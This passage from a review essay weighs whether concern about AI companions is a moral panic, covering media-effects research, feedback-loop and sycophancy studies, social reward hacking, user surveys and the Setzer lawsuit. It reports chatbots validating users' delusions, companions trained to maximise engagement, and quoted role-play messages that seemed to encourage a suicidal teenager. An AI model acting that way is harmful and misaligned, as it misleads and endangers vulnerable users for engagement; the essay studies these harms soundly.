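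People have also blamed a medium for a death in cases beyond the four suits. McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill* describes a street preacher who had never killed before he committed a triple murder in 1993, following at least 20 instructions from a book called *Hit Man*. A book can evidently help someone carry out a killing, whether or not it can make them want to kill. A chatbot that answers questions could give the same help.

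### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

Freethink's most useful proposal is that researchers should decide beforehand what would convince them that AI is, or is not, a problem for young people. They would state falsifiable hypotheses, test them with decent sample sizes and clinically validated measures, and look for nontrivial effects. These rules would limit the flexible scoring and arguments over thresholds that marked the dispute about violent games.

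But the essay does not name an outcome, a period or a threshold. Orben is more specific, asking researchers to study a use that sets the technology apart, name the population and time frame, explain why an effect of the size they found matters, and consider whether the influence runs in both directions.

A hypothesis that met these demands might be that teenagers assigned to confide in a companion every day for three months end up at least 0.2 SD lonelier, on a validated scale, than teenagers assigned a chatbot that only helps with homework. A trial would refute this if its whole confidence interval lay below 0.2 SD. With 85 people in each group, the interval would extend about 0.3 SD either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.05 SD would then be compatible with a rise in loneliness of 0.35 SD, so it would not prove that the alarm was false.

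People who accept the history of media scares can still disagree about whether to make policy before the evidence is complete. Freethink wants good research to come before legislation, and objects that California's chatbot law, SB 243, is based on two studies that had not been peer reviewed. Orben warns that by the time the evidence is complete, a technology may be too entrenched to change. She suggests that experts could recommend policies early while other researchers monitor the results, so that governments can correct mistakes.

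### Are companions similar enough?

The small effects of older media are a guide to companions only if the same causes apply, and researchers have not established what those causes were. Perhaps films had little influence because viewers knew they were fiction, or because a story written for millions rarely matched one viewer's troubles. If so, a companion that talks to a lonely user about that user's own life might have a larger effect. But perhaps family, friends and temperament matter far more than any pastime, in which case companions should have small effects too.

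Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* jokingly argues that AI differs from earlier media. A child who wanted to hear Osbourne's supposed message had to buy the album and turn the record backward by hand, while AI produces manias tailored to the user. EverQuest is a better precedent than a record because it responded to its players, but it did not write them personal replies.

Orben believes that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people notice, but she also thinks it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a truly harmful one. Her theory explains why people become alarmed about new technologies whether or not they are dangerous, so public alarm about companions is poor evidence that they are either harmful or safe.

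The list of past scares is also selective, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it proves justified. Under Markey and Ferguson's definition, nobody can know that the fear of companions is a moral panic without knowing how dangerous companions are. Their contrast with smoking is not a reliable test either, since a justified alarm can come before the data. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Reports of affected babies came before epidemiologists confirmed the link.

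Even for earlier media that seem harmless, the evidence is less clear than this argument requires. In 1969 the US Surgeon General's office began a million-dollar project to determine whether television violence made children aggressive. According to Behavioral Scientist, the project's 23 studies suggested that television might influence some children, depending on their personality, their parents' attitudes and violence in their community. The *New York Times* ran a headline saying that TV violence was harmless, and psychologists wrote in to object. Orben's history also casts doubt on the claim that better studies ended the earlier scares. In her account, the public mostly lost interest in radio and comics because something newer had arrived. It is well documented that the effects found for violent games shrank as methods improved, but one such case is weak evidence for a general rule.

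### The social media verdict

Social media is probably the closest precedent, since it also responds to users and selects material for each of them, but people disagree about whether it was harmful. Freethink counts the worry about it as a false alarm. In After Babel, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who campaign against children's use of social media, call it a disaster and expect the same companies to repeat it with chatbots.

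On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury sided with a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM. She had argued that a childhood addiction to social media made her mental health worse. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports that jurors held Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent both for how they built the two platforms and for not telling people about the dangers. The jury awarded $6 million in damages, half of them punitive, and assigned Meta 70% of the liability. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

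KGM's lawyers avoided the usual legal obstacle by attacking design features such as autoplay rather than the posts and videos she had seen. The jury also saw internal documents. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) describes Meta messages that compared the platform's effects to pushing drugs and gambling, and a YouTube memo that reportedly made "viewer addiction" a goal. These documents can show what the companies intended or knew, but not how well they succeeded. Meta argued that KGM had serious difficulties before she used social media.

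Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* argues that experts reject the idea of addiction on which the case rested. But the researcher it quotes describes a more even split among her colleagues. Some think compulsive use involves enough loss of control and withdrawal-like symptoms to justify a diagnosis. Others object that the research relies on self-reports, that its findings have not replicated, and that many heavy users have no clinical impairment unless they already had problems. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use is seriously damaging their lives.

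The jury decided only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, so its verdict is compatible with social media having little effect on most users. But anyone who treats the four failed suits as evidence that media are harmless should treat this one as evidence that they sometimes are not. It is more consistent to give none of the five much weight on the scientific question. Later settlements are even weaker evidence. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all settled with two more teenagers by early November, on confidential terms.

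### Has anyone measured a panic?

People who call the concern about AI a moral panic rarely check whether the public is panicking. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues tested this for ChatGPT in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). They list five marks of a moral panic: growing concern, hostility toward the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of the threat, and a sudden, short-lived eruption. To look for a growing sense of threat, they used software to score the tone of 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel of adults four times over the same months.

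They found no panic. The share of the panel that had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, but news coverage did not become more negative, and people who had probably seen more negative coverage did not become more pessimistic. Opinions grew slightly more favorable over time in the statistical model, but the plain averages hardly changed. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the adults on the panel were mildly pessimistic throughout, averaging 3.58 in the first of these surveys and 3.59 in the last, with a dip to 3.32 in between.

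This is evidence against the idea that every major new technology sets off a panic as soon as it spreads. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies, that journalists and politicians may have learned to react more calmly, or that the panic may not have happened yet, since past panics mostly concerned children. The study cannot rule out a later panic over companions, because it covered ChatGPT in general, surveyed only adults, and ended a year before Setzer's mother sued.

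Hudon's team studied more recent and more alarming coverage in 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. Many articles said that AI had contributed to the crisis or caused it, but the coverage cited clinical or police records for only one of the 36 cases and did not consistently mention other possible causes, such as earlier mental illness. Coverage like this could easily lead readers to overestimate the danger. Nobody knows whether it has, because, as Hudon points out in Open Forum, there is no reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm their users. Without that estimate, surveys can track how worried people are about companions but cannot show that people are too worried.

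## The view that companions differ in kind

Some researchers argue that AI companions affect people in ways that films and games cannot, so the small effects of those media are weak evidence of how companions affect people. One argument is that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs with every message. Another is that the relationship is two-way, unlike a viewer's bond with a newsreader. A third is that companies can tune a companion to keep each user coming back. Not everyone who makes these arguments thinks that companions are harmful.

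### The feedback loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are leaving him out. He tells a chatbot, which replies that their behavior does sound deliberate. He takes this as an independent opinion, so his next message is more suspicious. Because the chatbot's output depends on the whole conversation, its next reply is more suspicious too.

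Dohnány and colleagues attribute the loop to tendencies in both people and chatbots. People favor information that fits what they already believe. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them, partly because companies train them on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. Chatbots also produce fluent, confident text whether or not it is accurate. The man may therefore mistake a better-worded version of his own idea for outside confirmation.

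An invented example shows how a loop could differ from a fixed message. Suppose a belief has a strength from 0 to 100, and each message moves it a tenth of the way toward the strength that the message expresses:

new belief = old belief + 0.1 × (message − old belief)

Suppose each message moves a person's belief a tenth of the way toward the position it expresses. A viewer's belief starts at 20, and every episode of a series expresses 40. The belief rises to 22 after one episode and about 38 after 20 episodes, but it can never pass 40. A chatbot user also starts at 20, but the chatbot always returns the user's own belief enlarged by half. Its first message is 30, which moves the belief only to 21. The next message is 31.5, and the belief keeps growing by 5% a turn. After 20 turns it is about 53 and still rising.

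In this example the series has the larger effect for the first ten messages, so a short experiment could make the chatbot look harmless. The chatbot also widens differences between people that the series narrows. If a second person starts at 10, the two reach about 36 and 38 with the series, but about 27 and 53 with the chatbot.

These results depend on the chatbot exaggerating the user's belief and on nobody else influencing it. If the chatbot instead returned the belief reduced by a tenth, the belief would slowly fall, to about 16 after 20 turns. If friends and everyday experience pulled the belief a tenth of the way back toward 20 at every turn, it would level off at 40 with the chatbot and at 30 with the series. If that pull were less than half as strong, the belief would again climb toward the top of the scale with the chatbot. Isolated users have fewer people to test their beliefs against,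 so a loop could take them further. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people vulnerable to mental health problems, and list isolation as one of several reasons.

Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and each began by complaining that their team had not invited them to lunch. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated how paranoid each message was. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. So this feedback loop can arise between language models, but no human took part, and the researchers describe many aspects of their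 proposal as speculative.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label the messages that endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that the user's next message would endorse a delusion by about 46%.

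However, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence. Delusional ones almost tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The invented example leaves this out because its chatbot only amplifies what the user has just expressed. In the real conversations, a user could start to doubt a delusion and still get replies that supported it.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop exists outside simulations, but it does not establish that chatbots cause delusions. A change of subject could lead both the person and the chatbot to write more delusional messages, and with so many messages even a weak influence would improve the fit. Mehta and colleagues also describe another explanation, that the delusions would have developed anyway. Television and radio have often shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them. An experiment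 could separate the two explanations, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions for research.

### Games respond, and friends agree

Skeptics can point out that video games also respond to their players, yet violent games have only a small long-term association with aggression. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) describes LovePlus, an older game in which players have a simulated relationship with a character. Players said the character's affirmation made up for a lack of masculinity they felt in real life. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

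These precedents show that people can become attached to very simple programs. They are weaker evidence against the loop, because a game's writers usually decide in advance what its characters can say. In the invented example, such a game would send only fixed messages, and the most extreme one would limit how far the player's belief could rise. A language model has no such script, so it can take up the man's suspicion about his colleagues and add to it.

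A new mechanism could still have a small effect. If each message moved the belief a hundredth of the way instead of a tenth, 20 turns with the same exaggerating chatbot would raise it only from 20 to about 22. Nobody has measured how far a companion's messages typically move a user's beliefs over weeks of conversation.

Companions are harder to distinguish from human friends, who can say anything a chatbot can. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational user who is unsure about something, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing evidence if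 necessary.

Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer with the impartial chatbot, but half of them did with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented evidence to suit users misled more of them than one that invented it at random, so the loop added to the harm done by the false statements. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still leave out evidence against the user's opinion. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but some still became sure of the wrong answer.

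However, this model could also apply to a human flatterer. Chandra and colleagues point out that flatterers have always misled powerful people, and that teenage friends can make each other more anxious by repeatedly validating each other's negative thoughts, which psychologists call co-rumination. If a flattering friend has the same effect, companions may differ in kind from films but not from people.

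Dohnány and colleagues reply that companions differ from people too. Chatbots abandon their position too readily when a user challenges them, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can rewrite its instructions or start a new conversation. A chatbot is also available when a friend would be asleep. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which people's biases grew more when they interacted with AI than with other people. But the AI systems were not chatbots, so it is unclear whether the result applies to companions.

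The strength of the loop also depends on the product. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had several models write new chatbot replies for conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The original chatbots showed delusion-linked behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, 86% of the time. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.4 but about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. These figures exaggerate the improvement because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose harmful conversations. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50%.

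Longer conversations made several of the behaviors more common. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. No user received the new replies, so the test doesn't show how users would respond to them. Still, the differences are large enough that a finding about one companion may not hold for another, or for the same product a year later.

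### Is the relationship parasocial?

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial" in 1956 to explain why audiences felt they knew performers they saw on screen. The relationship was one-sided, the performer controlled it, and the performer and viewer could not change it together. The viewer could leave at any time without effort or obligation.

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that none of this is true of chatbots. A user and a chatbot take turns, each message depends on the one before, and both parties shape the conversation. Many chatbots also adapt to their users, so the relationship can develop. Some users put a lot of effort into the relationship and feel responsible for keeping the chatbot going. Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's actions depend on the other's, which doesn't require either side to have feelings or intentions.

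Maeda and Quan-Haase keep the word "parasocial" because they think the reciprocity is an illusion. In their account, a chatbot produces statistically likely text without understanding the situation, and the user fills in the missing meaning. They see the apparent conversation as two lines of one-way communication. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, also call the relationship one-sided, because only the user can be hurt.

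Banks replies that many human relationships are unequal, such as those between parents and children, and that people project thoughts and feelings onto their dogs without anyone calling the bond parasocial. The comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks, because a dog needs its owner and nobody has shown that a chatbot needs anything.

Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, take a middle position. They accept that the communication is reciprocal, since a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, but hold that the chatbot cannot truly care. Users often know this and feel close to the chatbot anyway. This seems right, and it suggests that the two sides disagree less about what chatbots do than about what "reciprocal" should mean.

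The exchange matters for media effects because each reply changes what the user reads and writes next. Whether the chatbot cares matters less directly. If two companions sent identical messages and the user believed the same things about both, the user would respond the same way even if only one cared. Caring would make a difference outside the conversation. For example, a friend who cared might notice that the user had stopped eating and call a relative.

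The choice of word can also distort research. Rupprechter and colleagues point to a questionnaire that asks users both whether their exchanges with Replika are mutual and whether Replika is like a friend. Researchers who use it to predict attachment are partly measuring attachment twice. In earlier work, two of these three researchers measured what users did instead of how the interaction felt, and the association fell from 0.73 to 0.20, which is closer to ordinary media effects.

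Banks's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that companions are unusually harmful. Banks thinks that calling these relationships parasocial feeds moral panics about loneliness, suicide and "AI psychosis", and considers the causal evidence for such harms mixed or limited. Companions could be a new kind of relationship and still have small effects.

### The commercial argument

Muldoon and Parke describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". People turn to companions to feel less lonely, but a company earns more if users stay dependent on its product, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Many companion apps are free to start with and charge for extras such as romantic content, which gives companies a reason to deepen a user's attachment before asking for money. Some users received unprompted voice messages, described as intimate, and had to pay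 to hear them.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain how a companion could become manipulative without anyone intending it. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its target in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Suppose a company trains a companion to produce longer conversations or higher ratings. If flattery or sad goodbyes have that effect, training will make them more common, even if users end up worse off. Kirk and colleagues call this social reward hacking. Knox and colleagues say that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion Microsoft released in 2014, explicitly optimized it for engagement.

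Companies normally find out whether a product is good for people partly by asking them. Kirk and colleagues argue that this check can fail with companions, because the relationship may change what users want and how they judge the companion. A man who has come to prefer his companion to his friends may rate it highly for that reason. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean designing AI systems that serve people's goals while taking this influence into account.

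Knox and colleagues add that a relationship with a companion has no natural end. A television series finishes, but a companion can continue for as long as the company runs it. The lack of an ending is partly a design choice. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away if their owners looked after them well.

Social media companies also tune their products to hold attention. Muldoon and Parke themselves compare companions to social media and gambling machines, and Kirk and colleagues accept that recommendation systems have long influenced what people want. Companions are new in that they can generate every message for one user and present the company's interest as affection, whereas a feed mostly selects posts that other people have written. That might make the tuning more effective, but the commercial incentive is the same.

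The incentive also varies with the business model. Muldoon and Parke report that most companion apps make their money mainly from subscriptions. They cite an estimate of about three cents in revenue per hour of use, which advertising could increase fivefold. A subscriber pays the same for ten hours as for a hundred, so the company gains from renewals rather than long conversations. With advertising, it would also gain from long conversations. Muldoon and Parke accept that making a service people value can benefit both the company and its users up to a point. A subscriber who feels worse may also cancel.

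Their argument also leaves out most people who use AI for companionship. They exclude general-purpose assistants because the incentives behind those products are different. But in the UK survey by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, most people who had used AI for companionship or support had used these assistants.

An incentive to create dependence does not show that companies succeed, or that the people who keep coming back are worse off. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* offers some evidence that companies can succeed, citing a 2026 study in which sycophantic replies increased users' trust and dependence. But people also return to friends and good books, so researchers have to measure wellbeing separately from use.

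### What would refute this view

The feedback loop should make a chatbot that replies to its user more influential than the same material in a fixed form. If a large trial lasting weeks ruled out any difference big enough to matter, that would count heavily against the view. The same result after only a few messages would count for less, because the loop needs time to build. Users' beliefs should also drift further apart with a sycophantic companion than with one that does not adapt to their opinions. If they didn't, either the loop would be too weak to matter or other people's influence would be canceling it out.

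If people who texted an agreeable stranger changed as much as people who spent the same number of hours with a companion, companions would still differ from films, but the difference would lie in how easily people can get that kind of conversation. The commercial argument would fail if users of a companion trained to maximize engagement were no worse off than users of an otherwise identical companion without that training. A single well-documented precedent, such as a LovePlus player who developed the same problem in the same way, would refute the claim that an outcome is unique to AI companions.

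Supporters could explain away many of these results, as supporters of the General Aggression Model have done with null results for violent games. They could say that the trial was too short, that the model was unusually safe or that the participants had too many friends. To avoid this, they would have to state before seeing the results which type of companion, which users and what length of use they mean, and the smallest effect they expect. Dohnány and colleagues say which users they expect to be most at risk, but not how large the effect should be or how long it should take to appear.

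## The view that harm falls on a few users and averages miss it

Some researchers think that the medium matters less than who uses it and how. They think companions do little harm to most users, as violent games did little harm to most players, but badly harm a few. The average effect could then be close to zero even if those few were in danger. Researchers first proposed this idea to explain why studies of television and games kept finding small effects.

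### Differential susceptibility

By 2013 researchers had published thousands of studies of media effects, and most of the effects were small to moderate at best. For example, Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, cite meta-analyses of violent games in which the average correlation with aggression ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. Poor measurement might explain such low figures, but Valkenburg and Peter also blame poor theory and reject the assumption that a medium affects all users equally.

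In their model, three kinds of susceptibility make a person more or less responsive to a medium. Dispositional susceptibility includes temperament, beliefs and moods. Developmental susceptibility depends on maturity, and social susceptibility on family, friends, school and culture. Suppose two 12-year-old boys play the same violent game. One has a quick temper and parents who accept hitting, while the other is calm and has parents who don't. The model predicts a larger effect on the first boy, who will respond more strongly during play in his thoughts, feelings and physical arousal. If the game makes him more aggressive, he may then choose more violent games and react to them even more strongly.

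The traits that make people react more strongly to media also influence which media they choose. A quick-tempered boy is more likely both to pick a violent game and to react to it. A strong correlation between violent games and aggression among quick-tempered boys could therefore reflect their choice of games, the effect of the games, or both.

For earlier media, Valkenburg and Peter report strong evidence that people's dispositions predict which media they use, but less evidence that dispositions change how they respond. Some studies did find that violent media reduced empathy with the characters more in viewers who were already aggressive. Evidence on age was scarce. Apparent differences between users can also come from measurement. In the violent-game studies, the gap between white and Hispanic participants may exist because researchers in Laredo used a better measure of aggression.

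In their model, Valkenburg and Peter expect a medium to have more influence when its content fits what the user already thinks and feels, and when the people around the user agree with it. If friends contradict a television program, most people believe their friends. Someone who confides only in a chatbot has no friends to contradict it, and a sycophantic chatbot will match the user's mood, whatever it is. The model is therefore compatible with the feedback loop that other researchers describe. A companion could be a new kind of medium and still harm only the most susceptible users.

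*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. It argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, so some people end up better off and others worse. But the interviewees could not know how they would have felt without the companion, and 30 interviews cannot show how common each outcome is.

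### What surveys of users show

Surveys can at least test whether some kinds of user fare worse than others. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). About 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described their favorite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers averaged each participant's answers to six questions, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, into a well-being score.

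People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used them as intensively (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Judging by the width of that interval, the gap is a little under 0.4 SD, larger than most of the media effects described so far.

The study also found that the gap was wider among intensive users, which sounds as if heavy use makes companionship more harmful. The coefficients suggest something milder. Among people with other main purposes, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each SD of extra intensity. The interaction was −0.31, so for companionship users

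slope = 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users' well-being was about the same however intensively they used the chatbots. The gap between them and other users widened with heavier use because the other users did better. The result for self-disclosure is more worrying, because companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

Both interactions depend on how the researchers identified companionship users. They appeared when participants reported their own main purpose, which identified only about 130 companionship users. Neither was significant when a language model classified participants by how they described their chatbots.

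If isolated people are the most susceptible, companionship use should be associated with a larger drop in well-being among people who have few friends or relatives to confide in. Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction, and concluded from a further test that any interaction was too small to matter. That conclusion may be too strong, because the confidence interval for the interaction runs from −0.14 to 0.28, which extends beyond the ±0.10 they had set as the smallest effect of interest.

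Intensity of use in general had a stronger positive association with well-being among people with smaller close networks, the opposite of what many people would expect. Each standard deviation increase in intensity went with 0.36 points more well-being among people whose close networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points more among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues describe the same result as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends, which also fits the numbers.

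Press coverage has nevertheless presented isolated people as the main victims. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) singles out people with limited social networks. The claim may come partly from the abstract of the 2025 version, where Zhang and colleagues said that the link with low well-being was stronger for people with little human support. The final version does not support that difference.

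The study also cannot show whether distressed people sought out the chatbots or the chatbots worsened their distress. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that confiding in chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once and say they cannot establish causation. Participants with smaller networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, which is some evidence that people with less support seek companions out. In chat logs that 237 participants donated, 18% of the most personal conversations involved suicidal thoughts. Distressed people clearly confide in these chatbots, but it is unclear from the logs when their distress began.

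Studies that follow people over time suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people in the study seemed to turn to chatbots for company and then become lonelier. The researchers call their findings exploratory.

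In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for distinct types of user. They reanalyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, most of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The answers covered how useful the AI was, how enriching and close the relationship felt, whether the AI seemed capable of feelings, and how far it had become part of the user's sense of self.

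Sahandi and Banks settled on five groups. The most attached group, 6.5% of the sample or about 30 people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. The least attached group was the loneliest, at 4.05. So strong attachment does not by itself identify the users who are doing badly. They call the link with loneliness weak because the groups accounted for only 4% of the variance. But that is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2, about the size Anderson's team reported for violent games and aggression.

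The groups accounted for far more of the variance (34%) in how much the AI made people feel close to others and cared for. Part of that link arises because the researchers used similar answers about closeness to form the groups.

This survey cannot show the direction of influence either. Companions may relieve loneliness, or people with good social lives may find it easier to enjoy them. The sample also consisted of active users, so it would miss anyone who quit after a bad experience. Because the groups were based on users' relationships with the AI rather than on mental health or age, the study only indirectly tests who is vulnerable.

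### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known severe case is that of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

The *New York Times* published some of the messages that month, and Readwise reproduces them. When Setzer wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that. She said she would not let him hurt himself or leave her, and that she would die if she lost him. He answered that perhaps they could die together and be free. On the night of his death, he promised to come home to her. According to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, she asked him to come as soon as possible, and when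 he asked what would happen if he came right away, she replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

Garcia reads these messages as encouragement. In her Senate testimony, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she said that the chatbot urged her son to "come home" and never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. Freethink's essay on AI moral panics argues instead that the chatbot discouraged suicide whenever Setzer raised it openly, and that the rest was vague enough to pass for fantasy role-play, in which coming home did not have to mean dying.

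How a chatbot's reply reads can depend on how much of it is quoted. Garcia's complaint says that when Setzer expressed doubts about a suicide plan, the chatbot replied that this was no reason "not to go through with it". ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives a fuller version that begins "Don't talk that way". That opening discourages him, but the next sentence, taken literally, encourages him to go ahead. The double negative may have been an error by the model, but a boy in crisis could have taken the reply either way.

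The published messages support Freethink's claim that the chatbot objected when Setzer wrote plainly about suicide. But they support Garcia's complaint that it did so while playing a lover who could not live without him, which is not how a responsible adult would respond. Even if the system generated the "come home" messages only as role-play, Setzer may not have taken them that way. The public record is also incomplete. Garcia testified that her lawyers had seen further messages from his last minutes, but that the company had kept her from reading them by claiming they were trade secrets.

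The messages also can't show whether the chatbot made him suicidal. He had been struggling with his mental health, so he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already distressed, and it may then have made the distress worse. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that the chatbot encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the failed lawsuits over Osbourne's song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Courthouse News reports that the company's lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference" to free-speech protection. On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway let claims including product liability and wrongful death proceed, though Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

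Her ruling on speech was narrow. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". MLex reported that this left the question open until both sides had gathered evidence. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, according to an Associated Press story carried by Middle Tennessee State University.

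She also treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design. The Dispatch explains that courts had refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product in a similar lawsuit, because the claim arose from the ideas in the game. Researchers face a similar task when they try to separate the effects of a companion's features from those of its messages. This is hard to do in Setzer's case, because the character's declarations of love were both a design choice and part of a story.

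The case ended before anyone had to prove what caused his death and before the court decided whether the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

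### Other severe cases, and why they give no rate

A chatbot might also do harm without sending any harmful message. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that without the chatbot, Sophie would have been more likely to open up to her best friend or her therapist. If she is right, the harm came from Sophie not talking to them, which a review of the chat log could not detect.

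Her mother may be right, but people also hide suicidal thoughts when they have no chatbot to tell. For someone who would have told nobody, a chatbot that recommends a crisis line might be better than nothing. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know how often people who confide in chatbots would otherwise have told a friend, a relative or a doctor.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in cases of delusion. Mehta and colleagues found signs that users and chatbots reinforced each other's delusional messages, but some of the 19 people they studied may have sought out a chatbot to discuss an unusual belief they already had.

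Collections of severe cases cannot give a rate, because that requires knowing both how many users suffered the outcome and how many users there were. All 19 people in one collection had experienced delusions, so the share who did was fixed at 100% from the start. Hudon's team found 36 mental health crises in news reports, but journalists pick cases that are shocking and obviously linked to a chatbot. They will miss many deaths in which nobody checked the person's phone, and include some in which the chatbot played no part.

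Many cases would also occur even if companions had no effect. Suppose ten million people use companions, and 5 in every 100,000 of them would suffer some severe outcome each year without one. That would be 500 cases a year. If companions doubled the risk, there would be 1,000, and if they prevented a fifth of the cases, there would be 400. A collection of 36 cases is compatible with all three totals. It also leaves out anyone whom a companion helped through a crisis, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that linked chatbots to suicide prevention.

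The cases still show which outcomes researchers should measure, and the chat logs suggest how a harm might develop. Such cases can also be the first sign of a real danger, as they were with thalidomide, but researchers have to compare users with non-users to find out how large the danger is.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Randomized trials can establish cause and effect, but they are poor at detecting harms to a small minority. Suppose that companions make 1% of users worse by a full SD and leave everyone else unchanged. Then

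average change = 0.01 × 1 SD = 0.01 SD

For a four-in-five chance of detecting an average difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

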